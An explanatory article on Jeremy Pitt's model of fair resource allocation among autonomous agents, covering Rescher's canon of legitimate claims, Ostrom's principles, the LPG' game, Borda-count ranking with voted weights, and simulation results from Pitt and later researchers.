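# Jeremy Pitt on fair resource allocation among autonomous agents: Rescher's legitimate claims and interactional justice

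## The problem of sharing a common pool, and Rescher's theory of justice

Fair resource allocation among autonomous agents is the problem of fairly dividing a shared stock among parties that each decide what to put in and what to take out. In this field, an agent is a program, or a person assisted by one, that makes its own decisions and may break the rules. The problem arises both in computer science, where networked devices share power and computing time, and in political philosophy, which has much older views on who deserves what.

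Jeremy Pitt, Professor of Intelligent and Self-Organising Systems at Imperial College London, builds formal models of social processes and tests them on simulated groups of autonomous agents. In 2012 he, Julia Schaumeier, Dídac Busquets and Sam Macbeth presented a conference paper that turned the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's theory of justice into a procedure for dividing resources. Pitt, Busquets and Macbeth followed it in 2014 with a journal article, *Distributive justice for self-organised common-pool resource management*.

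### Open systems

Pitt's work concerns open systems. *The pursuit of computational justice in open systems* (Pitt, Busquets and Riveret, 2013) uses the term for a set of agents of different origin that share a language but have no central controller. Nobody can assume that the agents will cooperate, have the same goals or follow the rules. Agents come and go, and a newcomer may be unknown to the others.

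A sensor network is a technical example, in which many small battery-powered devices take measurements, combine them and pass them on. Communication uses most of the power, so more accurate reports shorten the network's life. One remedy is for the devices to form clusters, each of which spreads the drain among its members while keeping the error in its reports below a limit. Ideally, all the batteries run out at about the same time after a long period of reliable reporting, rather than the network failing while some devices still have charge.

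Pitt and his co-authors use the energy grid of Schönau, a small German town, as a social example. Most households there produce energy and manage its distribution through a citizen-owned company. The residents had to press for a change in the law before they could own their part of the grid. Pitt calls such a mixture of people and computing devices a socio-technical system.

Battery power in one case and electricity in the other form a common-pool resource, a shared stock that members contribute to ("provision") and draw from ("appropriation"), and that overuse can exhaust. In *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis reject the two obvious ways to protect such a stock, splitting it into private holdings or putting somebody in charge of it, because a privatised system would no longer be open and a centralised one would no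 longer be distributed. Decisions also come too fast and too often for a human operator to keep up. When members supply the resource themselves, rather than drawing on a rain-filled reservoir, every calculation and every check for cheats uses up some of the stock.

Pitt also takes from Rescher the assumption of an economy of scarcity. There are enough resources to keep the members satisfied over time, but not enough to meet every demand at once.

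### Ostrom's commons

In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that people who share a resource will deplete it, even though its ruin is in nobody's long-term interest. He called this the tragedy of the commons. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who received the Nobel Prize for economics in 2009, did fieldwork on real commons and found that the tragedy was avoidable. In Spain, Switzerland, Japan and the United States, among other places, communities had sustained shared resources under their own rules, without private owners or a central authority.

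Other communities had also made rules, but failed. Ostrom compared the cases and arrived at eight principles for institutions that last. They include clear membership, monitors who answer to the members, penalties that start small and cheap ways to settle disputes. The second and third principles matter most for fair division. The second is that rules on provision and appropriation must fit local conditions, and the third is that the people those rules affect take part in choosing and changing them.

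The third principle requires at least two levels of rules. In Ostrom's terms, an operational-choice rule limits how much water each farmer may draw, and a collective-choice rule determines how the farmers set that limit. The collective-choice rule takes more effort and resources to change, so the farmers have a stable procedure for debating the limit. Pitt's software counterpart is the self-organising electronic institution, a group of agents with explicit, machine-readable rules that the members can change while the system runs.

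Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis expressed six of Ostrom's eight principles in a formal logic. In simulations, institutions that followed them endured. But an institution can endure and still be unfair. A group might keep to an agreed rule for years while the same few members always get too little. In the abstract of a talk on this work, Pitt's reason for adding Rescher's theory to Ostrom's principles is that agents can agree on rules and still end up with an unfair outcome.

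### The game

Economists study the temptation to free-ride with the linear public good game. Each of n players holds one unit of something and contributes a part of it, x, to the pool. Player i then earns

u_i = (A/n) × (sum of all contributions) + B × (1 − x_i), where A > B and A/n < B.

A player who contributes a unit gives up B and gets back only A/n, so a selfish player contributes nothing. Yet each player receives A if everyone contributes fully, and only B if nobody does. For example, with ten players, A = 2 and B = 1 (values invented for illustration), each player receives 2 if all contribute and 1 if none do, but a player who refuses while the other nine contribute receives 2.8.

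Pitt and colleagues thought this game unrealistic for open systems. Its players cannot take more than their share, and monitoring them is free. In the variant that they call LPG', neither holds. The game runs in rounds, all quantities lie between 0 and 1, and in each round an agent

- has resources g of its own;
- has a need q, which is always greater than g;
- demands an amount d from the pool;
- provides an amount p to the pool, at most g;
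- receives an allocation r;
- appropriates an amount r', which may exceed r.

An honest agent provides everything it has (p = g), demands no more than it needs (d ≤ q) and takes no more than its allocation (r' ≤ r). The group can police only the last of these rules, because g and q are private. Other agents can see what a member provides, but not what it keeps back. Monitoring also uses resources from the pool.

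At the end of the round the agent holds

R = r' + (g − p),

that is, whatever it took from the pool plus whatever it withheld. Nothing it has appropriated carries over to the next round. Its utility is

U = a × q + b × (R − q) if R ≥ q,
U = a × R − c × (q − R) if R < q.

Here a is the value of each unit the agent needs, b is the value of each unit beyond its need, and c is the loss for each needed unit it lacks.

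An example with invented numbers shows how an agent can gain by cheating. Suppose the agent has g = 0.4 and needs q = 0.7, it receives and takes 0.6 from the pool, and a = 2, b = 1 and c = 3. If it provides everything it has, it ends with R = 0.6, which is 0.1 short of its need, and its utility is 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.9. If it provides nothing and still gets 0.6, it ends with R = 1.0 and a utility of 2 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.3 = 1.7. Withholding nearly doubles its utility. But if every member provides nothing, the pool is empty, each has only its own 0.4, and utility drops to −0.1.

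Separately from utility, each agent keeps a running score of its satisfaction, σ, between 0 and 1. After each round

σ becomes σ + α × (1 − σ) if r ≥ d,
σ becomes σ − β × σ if r < d,

where α and β, also between 0 and 1, set how fast satisfaction grows and decays. An agent whose σ stays below a threshold τ for a given number of consecutive rounds leaves the group for good.

The condition in the satisfaction formula is all-or-nothing, so an agent that asks for 0.70 and receives 0.69 loses as much satisfaction as one that receives nothing. This is a crude model of how anyone feels about a near miss, and much of what follows depends on it.

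### Why a single criterion is not enough

Economists and computer scientists already have several definitions of a fair division. Pitt and Mertzani (2024) list four in *Distributive Justice*, a summer school lecture: a division may give everybody the same share, give everybody the same utility, do the most for the worst-off agent, or be envy-free (no agent would prefer another's share to its own). They object that many such criteria do not suit an economy of scarcity, that each covers only one aspect of the matter, and that they often leave out time.

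A small example, again with invented numbers, supports the complaint. Seven identical, honest agents each have 0.4 and need 0.7, so the pool holds 2.8 and the demands total 4.9.

If the pool is divided equally in each round, each agent gets 0.4. This meets nobody's demand, so everybody's satisfaction falls every round until all seven agents leave. Requiring envy-freeness has the same result, because when there is only one kind of good and more of it is always better, only equal shares prevent envy.

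The pool could instead meet four demands in full and send three agents away with nothing. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total utility, would be indifferent between the two schemes. With the weights used above, equal shares give each agent −0.1, or −0.7 in all. The other scheme gives four agents 1.4 each and three agents −2.1 each, which also comes to −0.7. As long as the agents share the same weights, moving a unit from one agent in need to another lowers the first agent's utility by a + c and raises the second's by the same amount. Every division that empties the pool and gives nobody more than it needs therefore has the same total. Maximising utility rules out waste but gives no reason to choose among these divisions, so it allows the same three agents to be sent away in every round.

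If the seven take turns, each has its demand met in four rounds out of seven, and if α equals β, its satisfaction averages about 0.57 in the long run. Whether that keeps it in the group depends on its threshold. No single round looks fair, so any fairness can be seen only across several rounds.

Turn-taking has its own weakness, because a member who withholds everything still gets a turn. Pitt and colleagues had run into this in earlier experiments, where the group rationed the pool equally regardless of how the agents behaved. They wanted a rule that would reward provision, encourage agents to state their needs accurately and discourage overdrawing. Such a rule has to depend on several facts about an agent, including what it has received, what it has put in and whether it has kept to its allocation.

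Work in the social sciences supported mixing criteria. The economist James Konow, whose 2003 survey Pitt and colleagues follow, sorted theories of distributive justice into three families, based on equality and need, on total welfare, and on desert. He concluded that one can combine theories from different families. Rescher had reached a similar view almost four decades earlier.

### Rescher's canons

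Nicholas Rescher, who died in 2024, wrote more than a hundred books. Gordon (2024), in *Moderation in the Pursuit of Justice Is a Virtue*, finds that much of this work shares the theme of pluralism, the view that truth comes from harmonising different perspectives and not from exclusive attention to one. Pitt uses an early book, *Distributive justice* (Rescher, 1967), which its subtitle calls a constructive critique of utilitarianism. Pitt cites it as 1966, its copyright year.

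Rescher argues that the slogan "the greatest good of the greatest number" contains two standards and gives no way to choose between them when they conflict. The philosopher Gilbert (1973) quotes this argument at length in *Utilitarianism and distributive justice*. Suppose three people can receive 3, 3 and 3 units of utility under one scheme, or 2, 2 and 6 under another. The second scheme yields the greater good, ten units against nine, but the first is better for the greater number, since two of the three people receive more under it.

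Gilbert thought utilitarianism could survive this objection. He argued that John Stuart Mill's version, properly read, ties justice to rights to life and liberty as necessary conditions of happiness, and can account for the principles of distribution that people find compelling. But he conceded that the objection holds against the classical version. If only the total counts, any distribution that reaches the maximum is as good as any other, as happened with the seven agents above.

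Rescher collected seven principles, including utility, that various thinkers had taken to be the whole or the main part of distributive justice. He called them canons and judged each inadequate by itself. The table lists them, with an invented example for each from a neighbourhood that shares its electricity.

| Canon: treat people according to | What can go wrong if nothing else counts |
|---|---|
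| equality | A household that hoards its power gets as much as one that shares everything. |
| need | The most wasteful household comes first, and no one can check what it says it needs. |
| actual productive contribution | A family with a shaded roof goes short, however badly off it is. |
| effort and sacrifice | Someone who toils over a panel that barely works outranks the supplier of half the street. |
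| socially useful services | The volunteer who keeps the accounts gets power before a neighbour on a ventilator. |
| supply and demand | Whoever has power to spare on one windless night can claim the most, whatever they did all year. |
| ability, merit or achievement | The best engineer in the street has priority even if she contributes nothing. |

Each canon fails in these cases because it picks out one real ground for a share and excludes all the others. Rescher later concluded in *Fairness* (2002), in passages that Gordon reproduces, that unequal shares are unfair only between people whose valid claims are equal. Nobody thinks it unfair, for example, that the winner of a race gets a prize and the losers do not, that a worker gets a wage and an onlooker nothing, or that a ship's captain earns more than the cabin boy.

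Rescher replaced the seven canons with a single canon of claims, which holds that justice consists in treating people according to their legitimate claims, positive and negative. A positive claim is a ground for a larger share, such as having put a lot into the pool, while a negative claim is a ground for a smaller one, such as a record of taking more than one's allocation. The old canons remain as a list of possible grounds. Applying the canon of claims in each context requires deciding which claims are legitimate, how to combine them if there are several, and how to settle any conflicts between them.

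This is more a specification for a theory of who gets what than a theory itself, since two groups could both accept the canon of claims and still divide the same pool quite differently. Rescher's later work narrows the first question. He rejected the approach of asking what ideally rational agents would choose if they designed a society from nothing. He argued that people make claims within an existing social and legal order and have to start from there. But custom alone does not make a claim valid. There must also be good reason to think that the practice behind it benefits the group, on balance and in its actual circumstances. This requirement resembles Ostrom's demand that rules fit local conditions.

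Pitt answers the second and third questions with a vote in which each canon ranks the agents and the agents adjust each canon's weight. The vote applies Ostrom's third principle, but Pitt's standard of fairness differs from Rescher's. Pitt and Mertzani consider the result objectively fair if everyone agrees on the legitimate claims and on how to adapt them, whereas Rescher asked whether a practice benefits the group, which the group can misjudge. For example, a majority of households with sunny roofs might vote to give need very little weight.

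The two also treat feelings differently. Rescher rejected envy-freeness as a definition of fairness because it depends on people's tastes. A man may be happy, out of generosity or self-loathing, to let his rival take most of the goods, but that does not make the division fair. He thought an arbiter should judge the claims and leave people to feel as they like about their fair shares. In LPG', dissatisfaction affects the other agents too, because agents that stay dissatisfied leave and the pool loses their future contributions.

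Late in life Rescher doubted that there could be "any sort of technical fix for resolving the conundrum of justly allocating insufficiency". Pitt and Mertzani tell their students that there is a fair way to do it, and that they can say so when they hear otherwise. Pitt can be confident of this because he is dealing with an economy of scarcity, in which the pool falls short in any one round but the same members return for the next. An agent that goes without in one round can then have a stronger claim in a later one.

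## How legitimate claims become rankings, votes and allocations

In each round of the LPG' game, Pitt's procedure ranks the agents under every canon and combines the rankings into a queue. One agent, the head, then allocates the pool in queue order until nothing is left. Afterwards the agents vote on how much weight each canon should carry in the next round, but they never vote directly on who gets what.

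### The ranking functions

Pitt and colleagues turned the canons into functions that sort the members by their record. The record can hold only what others can observe, so it leaves out what an agent has (g) and what it needs (q). Pitt and Mertzani list eight functions.

| Canon | What the function measures | Who ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| equality | average allocation per round | lowest |
| equality | share of rounds with any allocation at all | lowest |
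| equality | satisfaction, σ | lowest |
| need | average demand | lowest |
| productive contribution | average provision | highest |
| effort | number of rounds as a member | highest |
| socially useful services | number of rounds served as head | highest |
| supply and demand | number of rounds in which the agent took exactly its allocation | highest |

The canon of ability, merit or achievement has no function, because Pitt and his co-authors saw nothing in the game for it to measure.

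The first two functions measure different things, the average size of an agent's allocations and how often it receives one. Torrent-Fontbona, López and colleagues explain in *Self-Organising Energy Demand Allocation through Canons of Distributive Justice in a microgrid* why they kept both when they adapted the procedure to a small electricity network whose generators compete to supply the load. An agent that gets one huge allocation and then nothing for a long time can have a respectable average, so only the frequency shows the problem. An agent that gets a little in every round has a perfect frequency but a poor average.

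Counterintuitively, the function for need favours the agents that have asked for least. In *A Computational Justice Model for Dynamic Resource Allocation in Ad Hoc Networks*, Ospina and Sánchez (2025) assume that similar agents demand about the same amount in the long run, and reason that the one that has asked for least so far is most in need now. The function also discourages exaggeration, because an agent that inflates its demands moves down this ranking.

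Effort, service as head and compliance are running totals, which favours long-standing members. A member of 100 rounds who overdrew in 40 of them has 60 compliant rounds, and so outranks on compliance a newcomer with 20 rounds, all compliant. Dividing by length of membership would fix this for compliance. Taken literally, the compliance test also fails an honest agent that collects less than its allocation because a cheat has already emptied the pool.

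### From rankings to a queue

To combine the rankings, Pitt uses the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter ranks the candidates and each rank earns a fixed number of points. The eight functions act as the voters and the agents are the candidates. With n agents, the agent at rank k earns n − k + 1 points, so first place earns n and last place earns 1. The total score of agent i is

B(i) = sum over all functions f of w_f × (n − k_f(i) + 1),

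where k_f(i) is the agent's rank under function f and w_f is the weight of that function, between 0 and 1.

The head works down the whole list, meeting each agent's demand in full until the pool runs out, rather than stopping at the winner as an ordinary election would. In Ospina and Sánchez's version, the agent whose demand exceeds what remains gets the remainder. Serving a few agents fully instead of everybody partly suits LPG', where a partial allocation lowers an agent's satisfaction as much as receiving nothing.

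Pitt and Mertzani illustrate the count with three agents and three canons, C1 to C3, each with a weight of one third.

| Points given by | a1 | a2 | a3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| C2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Weighted score | 1.67 | 2 | 2.33 |

The head serves a3 first, then a2, then a1. Each agent comes first under one canon, so counting only first places would produce a tie. Agent a3 wins because the other two canons both put it second. Pitt and Diaconescu write in *The Algorithmic Governance of Common-Pool Resources* that the Borda count is attractive because it is more likely than a simple majority vote to produce a consensus.

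The head could ignore the queue, and Pitt's formal rules account for this by separating power from permission. Once the canons' votes have been counted, the head has the power to allocate to any member, so the allocation takes effect whoever receives it. But the head has permission to serve only the agent at the front. If it serves a friend out of turn, the allocation is valid but the head has broken a rule. The head must declare the queue before it allocates anything, so the other members can check whether it followed the order.

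### Voting on the weights

At the end of the round, the agents in turn vote on the canons. Each agent ranks the canons by how many points each canon gave it, and tied canons split the points for their places equally. In the example, C1 gave a1 three points, while C2 and C3 gave it one each, so a1 gives 3 points to C1 and splits the remaining 2 + 1 between C2 and C3, giving them 1.5 each.

| Points given by | C1 | C2 | C3 |
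|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| a2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| a3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Total | 5.5 | 6 | 6.5 |

The average total is 6. C1 falls below it and loses weight, C3 exceeds it and gains weight, and C2 stays where it is.

For the size of the change, Ospina and Sánchez give a formula that, as printed, would make the weight of every below-average canon negative. They presumably mean it as the amount to add to the old weight:

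new w = w + w × (canon's total − average total) / (sum of all totals).

Ospina and Sánchez then rescale the weights to add up to 1. In the example, the new weights are 0.324, 0.333 and 0.343, so a single vote changes little, and a canon needs many good or bad rounds before its weight becomes very large or very small. They also multiply each canon's total by its current weight before comparing the canons, which helps the one already ahead. If the weights were 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and the agents gave all three canons the same points, the weight of 0.4 would still rise.

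The agents take turns because of the ranking functions, not the vote on the weights itself. Once the head has met a3's demand, a3 has a higher average allocation, a higher frequency of allocation and more satisfaction, all of which count against it under equality. If the three canons ranked the agents the same way in the next round, the new weights would put a3 first again.

*Distributive Justice for Fair Auto-adaptive Clusters of Connected Vehicles* (Garbiso, Diaconescu and colleagues, 2018), which Pitt co-authored, uses a simpler version of the vote. Cars on a highway form clusters, and one car in each cluster relays everybody's data through its own mobile subscription, so the cars have to share a burden fairly. When a cluster needs a new relay, each car votes for the canon that favours it most, and each canon's weight is its share of the votes. Nothing carries over from earlier elections,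 and a canon with no votes gets zero weight. Under this rule, the three agents above would each name a different canon and the weights would stay equal.

Under either rule, voting does not help an agent that does equally badly under every canon. In Pitt's version, such an agent gives all the canons the same points, which leaves their order unchanged. No set of weights could move it up the queue anyway. It would need a new canon, which the agents have no way to propose.

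### Whether the functions fit the canons

Some of the functions have little to do with the canons they stand for. The function for need measures demand, and Miller, in *Needs-Based Justice*, asks whether anyone can clearly separate needs from other demands, such as those that express a preference. Pitt's function does not separate them. It ranks agents lower the more they demand, which makes sense only if all agents need about the same in the long run. Suppose that one household runs a ventilator and honestly needs 0.9 in every round, while its neighbour needs 0.5. The household with the ventilator will always rank below its neighbour on the canon of need. It may rank higher on satisfaction if its demands often go unmet, but satisfaction counts as a measure of equality.

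Torrent-Fontbona and colleagues, including Pitt, changed this. In their electricity network, the neediest generator is the one with the lowest satisfaction, meaning the one whose allocations have most often failed to match its requests. This is closer to the ordinary meaning of "needy", although an agent that keeps requesting luxuries and not getting them would also count as needy.

Effort is also hard to measure. The number of rounds an agent has been a member measures loyalty, and a loyal agent may do very little. A better measure would be the share of its own resources that an agent gives up. An agent that has 0.2 and provides all of it makes a greater sacrifice than one that has 0.9 and provides 0.5, even though the second contributes more. But this share depends on g, the amount the agent has, which is private, so an agent that holds resources back could appear to have little to give.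 The cars avoid this problem because serving as a relay uses up a data allowance that the mobile operator can see. Garbiso and colleagues count how often each car has served and use this count for both effort and social utility.

Supply and demand is the poorest fit to its name, because Pitt's version measures compliance with the rules. Ospina and Sánchez restate the function as a test of all three rules of the game, but add that in practice it tests only the rule on appropriation, the one the group can check. It is sensible to reward members for keeping to their allocations, but that record has no obvious connection with how scarce or wanted their contributions are. Torrent-Fontbona and colleagues again come closer to the name. They favour generators that can produce when there is demand and the others cannot, such as a battery at night in a network of solar panels. They could drop the compliance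 test because they assumed that every generator reports its limits truthfully.

One defence of all these choices is that Rescher thought the legitimacy of a claim depends on context, and Pitt and Diaconescu describe the functions as covering only the canons relevant in the setting. A group can therefore use any measure of effort its members accept, even one a philosopher would not recognise. This is a good defence of the procedure, but it leaves Rescher's list as little more than a set of headings, because the agents are affected by the measures chosen under them. "Need" means a low demand in the original game, frequent disappointment in the electricity network, and a nearly exhausted data allowance among the cars.

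The agents do not choose the measures, although Ostrom's third principle would give them a say. They can change the weights, and Pitt's wider framework would also let a group replace the allocation method itself, for example with rationing or a random draw. Within the method of legitimate claims, however, the designer has already decided what counts as need, and members can respond to a bad function only by voting its weight down towards zero.

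The designer's choice of starting weights can also favour one canon. If all eight functions start with the same weight, as they did for Torrent-Fontbona and colleagues, equality has three eighths of the total because three functions represent it, while every other canon has one eighth. The agents can reduce this bias by voting, but it isn't corrected automatically because they vote on each function separately. If the members are evenly divided, every function scores about the average and equality keeps its larger share. Giving each canon one sixth, and splitting equality's sixth among its three functions, would remove the bias.

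### Weaknesses of the voting rule

A ranking records who has the stronger claim but not how much stronger it is. If three agents have provided 0.90, 0.31 and 0.30 on average, they earn 3, 2 and 1 points for their contribution, so the gap of 0.59 between the first two counts the same as the gap of 0.01 between the last two. The philosopher John Broome holds that the size of these gaps matters, because fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims* (2016) discusses his theory. Miller similarly asks whether the neediest should always come first or whether everybody should get something in proportion to their need.

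Rankings do have a practical advantage, since places in a ranking can be added together even when the claims behind them are measured in different units, such as units of electricity and rounds of membership. Proportional shares would also work badly in LPG', because agents with equal claims would get equal shares, which met nobody's demand in the earlier example of the seven agents. A met demand is, in effect, an indivisible good. For such goods Broome recommends a lottery in which stronger claims have better odds, so that even a weak claimant has some chance every time. An agent at the back of a Borda queue has no chance in that round if the pool runs out before its turn, but it gets a better position under equality in the next one.

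Another weakness of the Borda count is that newcomers can reverse the order of two existing agents, which matters in an open system, where agents come and go. Suppose that A ranks above B under two canons and B ranks above A under a third, all with equal weights. With only these two agents, A leads by 5 points to 4. Two newcomers then join, ranking below both A and B under the first two canons but between B and A under the third. B now leads by 10 points to 9, although neither A nor B has done anything differently.

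Agents may also vote dishonestly on the weights. In the three-agent example, a1 cannot raise its own favourite, C1, by misreporting, because it already gives C1 the maximum. But it can decide whether C2 or C3 gains weight by breaking its tie between them. If it ranks C2 second, the totals for C1, C2 and C3 become 5.5, 6.5 and 6, and C2 gains weight instead of C3. If it ranks C3 second, they become 5.5, 5.5 and 7. C2 and C3 are equally bad for a1's own score, but C2 puts a2 first, and a2 is just ahead of a1 in the queue, so a1 does slightly better by favouring C3. Similarly, a3 can push C2 below the average by ranking it last, which lengthens a3's lead over a2.

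Each of these misreports moves a weight by only about 0.01, and the liar needs to know how the canons rank the other agents and how those agents will vote. The cars are less able to do this, since each knows only its own figures and casts a single vote. A coalition that coordinated its votes over many rounds could do more damage.

Another objection is that the original method requires a lot of computation because of its repeated rounds of voting, according to Ospina and Sánchez. In LPG', administration also uses up part of the members' pooled resources. By Ospina and Sánchez's own analysis, however, the work of ranking the agents and allocating the resource grows only slightly faster than the number of agents. In a sensor network, sending the ballots may be a greater burden than this computation, because communication is what drains the batteries.

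Ospina and Sánchez make a more serious criticism, that ranking agents by how often they have received an allocation is too lenient on cheats, because an agent that breaks the rules can still move up the queue. They removed that function from their version. They accept that this makes the system less participatory, and they leave the choice to designers, depending on how much autonomy the agents have. But the two equality functions they kept have the same flaw. Average allocation and satisfaction both depend on what the head allocates to an agent (r), not on what the agent actually takes (r'). An agent that is allocated nothing and takes 0.5 in every round has an average allocation of zero and falling satisfaction, so it ranks near the top on both. Compliance is the only one of the eight original functions that directly counts the theft against it.

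## What the simulations found about fairness over time

A procedure with these weaknesses might still work well enough in practice. Pitt and his co-authors tested it on simulated groups that played LPG' for many rounds, with some members cheating. They used Presage2, a platform for simulating societies of agents (Macbeth et al., 2012).

### The experiments

For each run, the experimenters chose the number of agents, the proportion of cheats, and how inclined the cheats were to hold back resources or take more than their allocation. They also set how quickly agents became satisfied or dissatisfied. They then measured how much utility honest agents and cheats obtained, how long each kind stayed, and how unequal the allocations were.

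Some runs had a single group, which used either all eight ranking functions or only some of them. Others had several groups with different allocation methods. Pitt and Mertzani list four methods: random allocation, equal rationing, legitimate claims with fixed weights, and legitimate claims with weights that the agents adjust by voting.

Only a group that used the full set of claim functions and let its members vote on the weights both lasted and benefited its honest members. Over a whole run, its allocations were fairer than those of groups that used rationing or fixed weights. A series of rather unfair rounds produced a very fair allocation overall. When there were several groups, honest agents preferred to join this one.

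Pitt and colleagues report these findings without figures in their 2013 summary, so it is hard to judge how large the advantages were. Ospina and Sánchez, citing the 2014 article, describe the typical population as 27 honest agents and three selfish ones. When agents "preferred" a group, this probably reflected little more than how often it met their demands, because they have no views about justice and leave a group only when they are dissatisfied.

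### How unfair rounds can add up to a fair whole

To measure fairness, Pitt and colleagues take everything the head has allocated to an agent over the run and divide it by everything the agent has demanded. Call this fraction x. The Gini index then compares the fractions of all n agents:

G = (sum of |x_i − x_j| over all i and j) / (2 × n² × average x).

The index is 0 if every agent has received the same fraction of what it asked for, and it approaches 1 as one agent gets everything.

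Suppose three agents each demand the whole pool in every round, and the head gives it to each of them in turn. In the first round the fractions are 1, 0 and 0. The differences add up to 4 (each pair counts twice) and the average is 1/3, so G = 4 / (2 × 9 × 1/3) = 0.67, the least fair score possible for three agents. But after three rounds each agent has received a third of what it asked for, and the index is 0.

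Whenever the head meets some demands in full and the rest not at all, the index for that round is the share of agents it turns away. The seven agents from the earlier example, whose pool covers four demands at a time, would score 3/7, or 0.43, in every round, but their accumulated allocations would score 0 after seven rounds of taking turns. Pitt and Mertzani chart the index over 100 rounds, for single rounds and for accumulated allocations, on a scale that ends at 0.45. If they calculated the single rounds in the same way, the head never turned away much more than two fifths of the members.

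Equal rationing probably did worse on this measure of equality because the index compares the fractions of their demands that agents receive, not the amounts. Suppose three agents share a pool of 1.2 and demand 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Rationing gives each agent 0.4, which is all of the first demand, two thirds of the second and half of the third, so the index is 0.15. If the agents make the same demands every time, the index stays at 0.15 however long they play, whereas a queue can let the worse-served agents catch up.

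Pitt's fairness comparison unfortunately omits random allocation, which can also produce a fair total from unfair rounds. If the head served a random half of the members in each round, and all demands were equal, the index would be 0.5 after one round and about 0.06 after 100. A queue that sends recently served agents to the back reaches a fair total in far fewer rounds. Still, a fair total is not by itself evidence for Rescher's theory.

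Ospina and Sánchez did score random allocation, but in a different game, a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the common stock recovers if the agents keep to their allocations and shrinks if they don't. With honest agents and 2,500 rounds, the index was 0.0000 for equal shares, 0.0013 for random allocation and 0.0029 for legitimate claims with fixed weights. By this measure, legitimate claims were the least fair of the three, although all three scores are close to perfect. Average utility differed far more. It was 0.90 under legitimate claims and less than 0.001 under each of the other two methods.

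That contrast somewhat overstates the advantage of legitimate claims. Ospina and Sánchez's random method handed out random amounts regardless of what agents had asked for, so an agent with a small demand could get a large share, or the reverse. A lottery that met demands in full, in random order, would have been a stronger alternative. But like turn-taking, it would reward members who withhold everything, which may be why random allocation failed to keep Pitt's groups together.

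### What the index leaves out

Dividing by demand makes an agent that exaggerates look underserved. If two agents each need 0.5 and each receive 0.5, but one of them asked for 1, the index is 0.17. To bring it to 0, the head would have to give the liar twice as much as the honest agent.

Demand is also the only ground for a larger share that the index includes, so a group that gave its best contributors more could score as unfair even if its allocation was just by Rescher's standard. Pitt based the procedure on the idea that no single criterion is enough, but evaluated it by a single criterion close to the canon of equality.

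This makes two of the findings hard to reconcile. If the procedure benefits honest agents by giving them a larger fraction of their demands than cheats get, the index should go up, not down. One possible explanation is that the cheats became dissatisfied and left, and the index covered only the agents who remained. In that case, some of the measured fairness would come from losing the agents who had been treated worst.

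Honest agents may also leave before their turn comes. For example, four agents might be served in strict rotation, one per round, with satisfaction starting at 0.5, α set to 0.1, and any agent leaving after three consecutive rounds with satisfaction below 0.1. If β, the rate at which satisfaction decays, is also 0.1, all four stay. If β is 0.4, the first agent leaves after ten rounds, even though the rotation is as even as possible. Similarly, Ospina and Sánchez found that agents' utility in their game fell as β rose from 0.1 to 0.6, and they concluded that the method depends on stable social conditions.

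### Cheats in a different game

Ospina and Sánchez also tested whether the vote on the weights protects a group against cheats. They compared Pitt's original set of functions with their own version, which leaves out allocation frequency. The selfish agents in these runs sometimes demanded more than they needed. The table gives the averages from two sets of runs.

| Functions | Weights | Share of the stock left at the end | Utility of honest agents | Utility of selfish agents |
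|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitt's original set | fixed | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Pitt's original set | adjusted by vote | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| without allocation frequency | fixed | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| without allocation frequency | adjusted by vote | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.22 |

With the original functions, voting doubled what was left of the stock and made honest agents much better off. This is good support for Pitt's first finding, and it comes from researchers outside his group using a game he did not design. But the vote may have helped mainly by reducing the weight of a function that should not have been included. In the lower half of the table, where Ospina and Sánchez had removed that function, fixed weights did better than voting had done with the full set, and adding the vote made things worse.

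A vote that can correct a designer's mistake still has some value, since designers won't always know which function is the bad one. Ospina and Sánchez also tried a genetic algorithm, which breeds new sets of weights from the ones that have satisfied the agents best. It left 0.85 of the stock, hardly more than fixed weights did. Their method gradually became less effective against three exaggerating agents as the group grew from 20 to 100, even though those three were then a much smaller share of the group.

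Cheating on appropriation, where selfish agents took more than their allocations, did far more damage than exaggeration. No version of the method left more than 3% of the stock, and the satisfaction of honest agents fell to about zero. Yet Pitt's original version with voting scored 0.01 on the Gini index, the same as when the cheats only exaggerated. The index is calculated from what the head allocates, not what agents actually take, and it can be the same whether the whole group does well or is ruined.

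Theft has longer-lasting effects in the prisoner's dilemma than in LPG', which may explain why the group collapsed there even though Pitt found that his procedure produces a lasting group. In LPG' the members refill the pool every round, so a theft mostly reduces what the others get that round. In the prisoner's dilemma the damage to the stock carries over. Dissatisfied agents there also start taking too much instead of leaving, so a few cheats can turn the honest majority into cheats. A fishery is more like the prisoner's dilemma, and a group of households with solar panels and no batteries is more like LPG'.

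Ospina and Sánchez suggest adding penalties for agents that take too much. Pitt and Schaumeier had already tried penalties in LPG', in experiments that used rationing, and found that enforcement can do as much damage as cheating. Without a cap on monitoring, frequent cheating led the agents to check each other more and more until monitoring used up the entire pool. In some populations, the agents would have lost less by tolerating a little cheating.

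### Trusted heads and language-model agents

In Pitt's game, the other members can check the head's queue only if they have the same records. In two 2016 papers, *Distributed distributive justice* and *Voices of justice*, David Kurka and Pitt studied how to allocate resources without a single trusted head. The members then have to settle competing claims among themselves, although each may have seen only part of what the others did.

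Pitt's simulated agents are also much simpler than people or current AI systems. In an earlier experiment with the ordinary public good game, each agent became more likely to comply after any round in which most of its group had complied. Groups with almost full compliance eventually formed, even when every agent started with only a 20% chance of complying. That outcome depends heavily on the agents being programmed to follow the majority, and it is weak evidence about agents that can argue, make promises or lie.

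In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) had groups of 8 or 20 language-model agents harvest from a common pool that regrew between cycles, for at most six cycles. In some groups, four candidates with assigned personalities, from altruistic to competitive, proposed policies in each cycle, and the other agents elected one candidate as leader. Other groups had the same leader throughout or no leader. The researchers ran 640 simulations with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all since superseded. The prompts encouraged honesty in half of the simulations and allowed deception in the other half.

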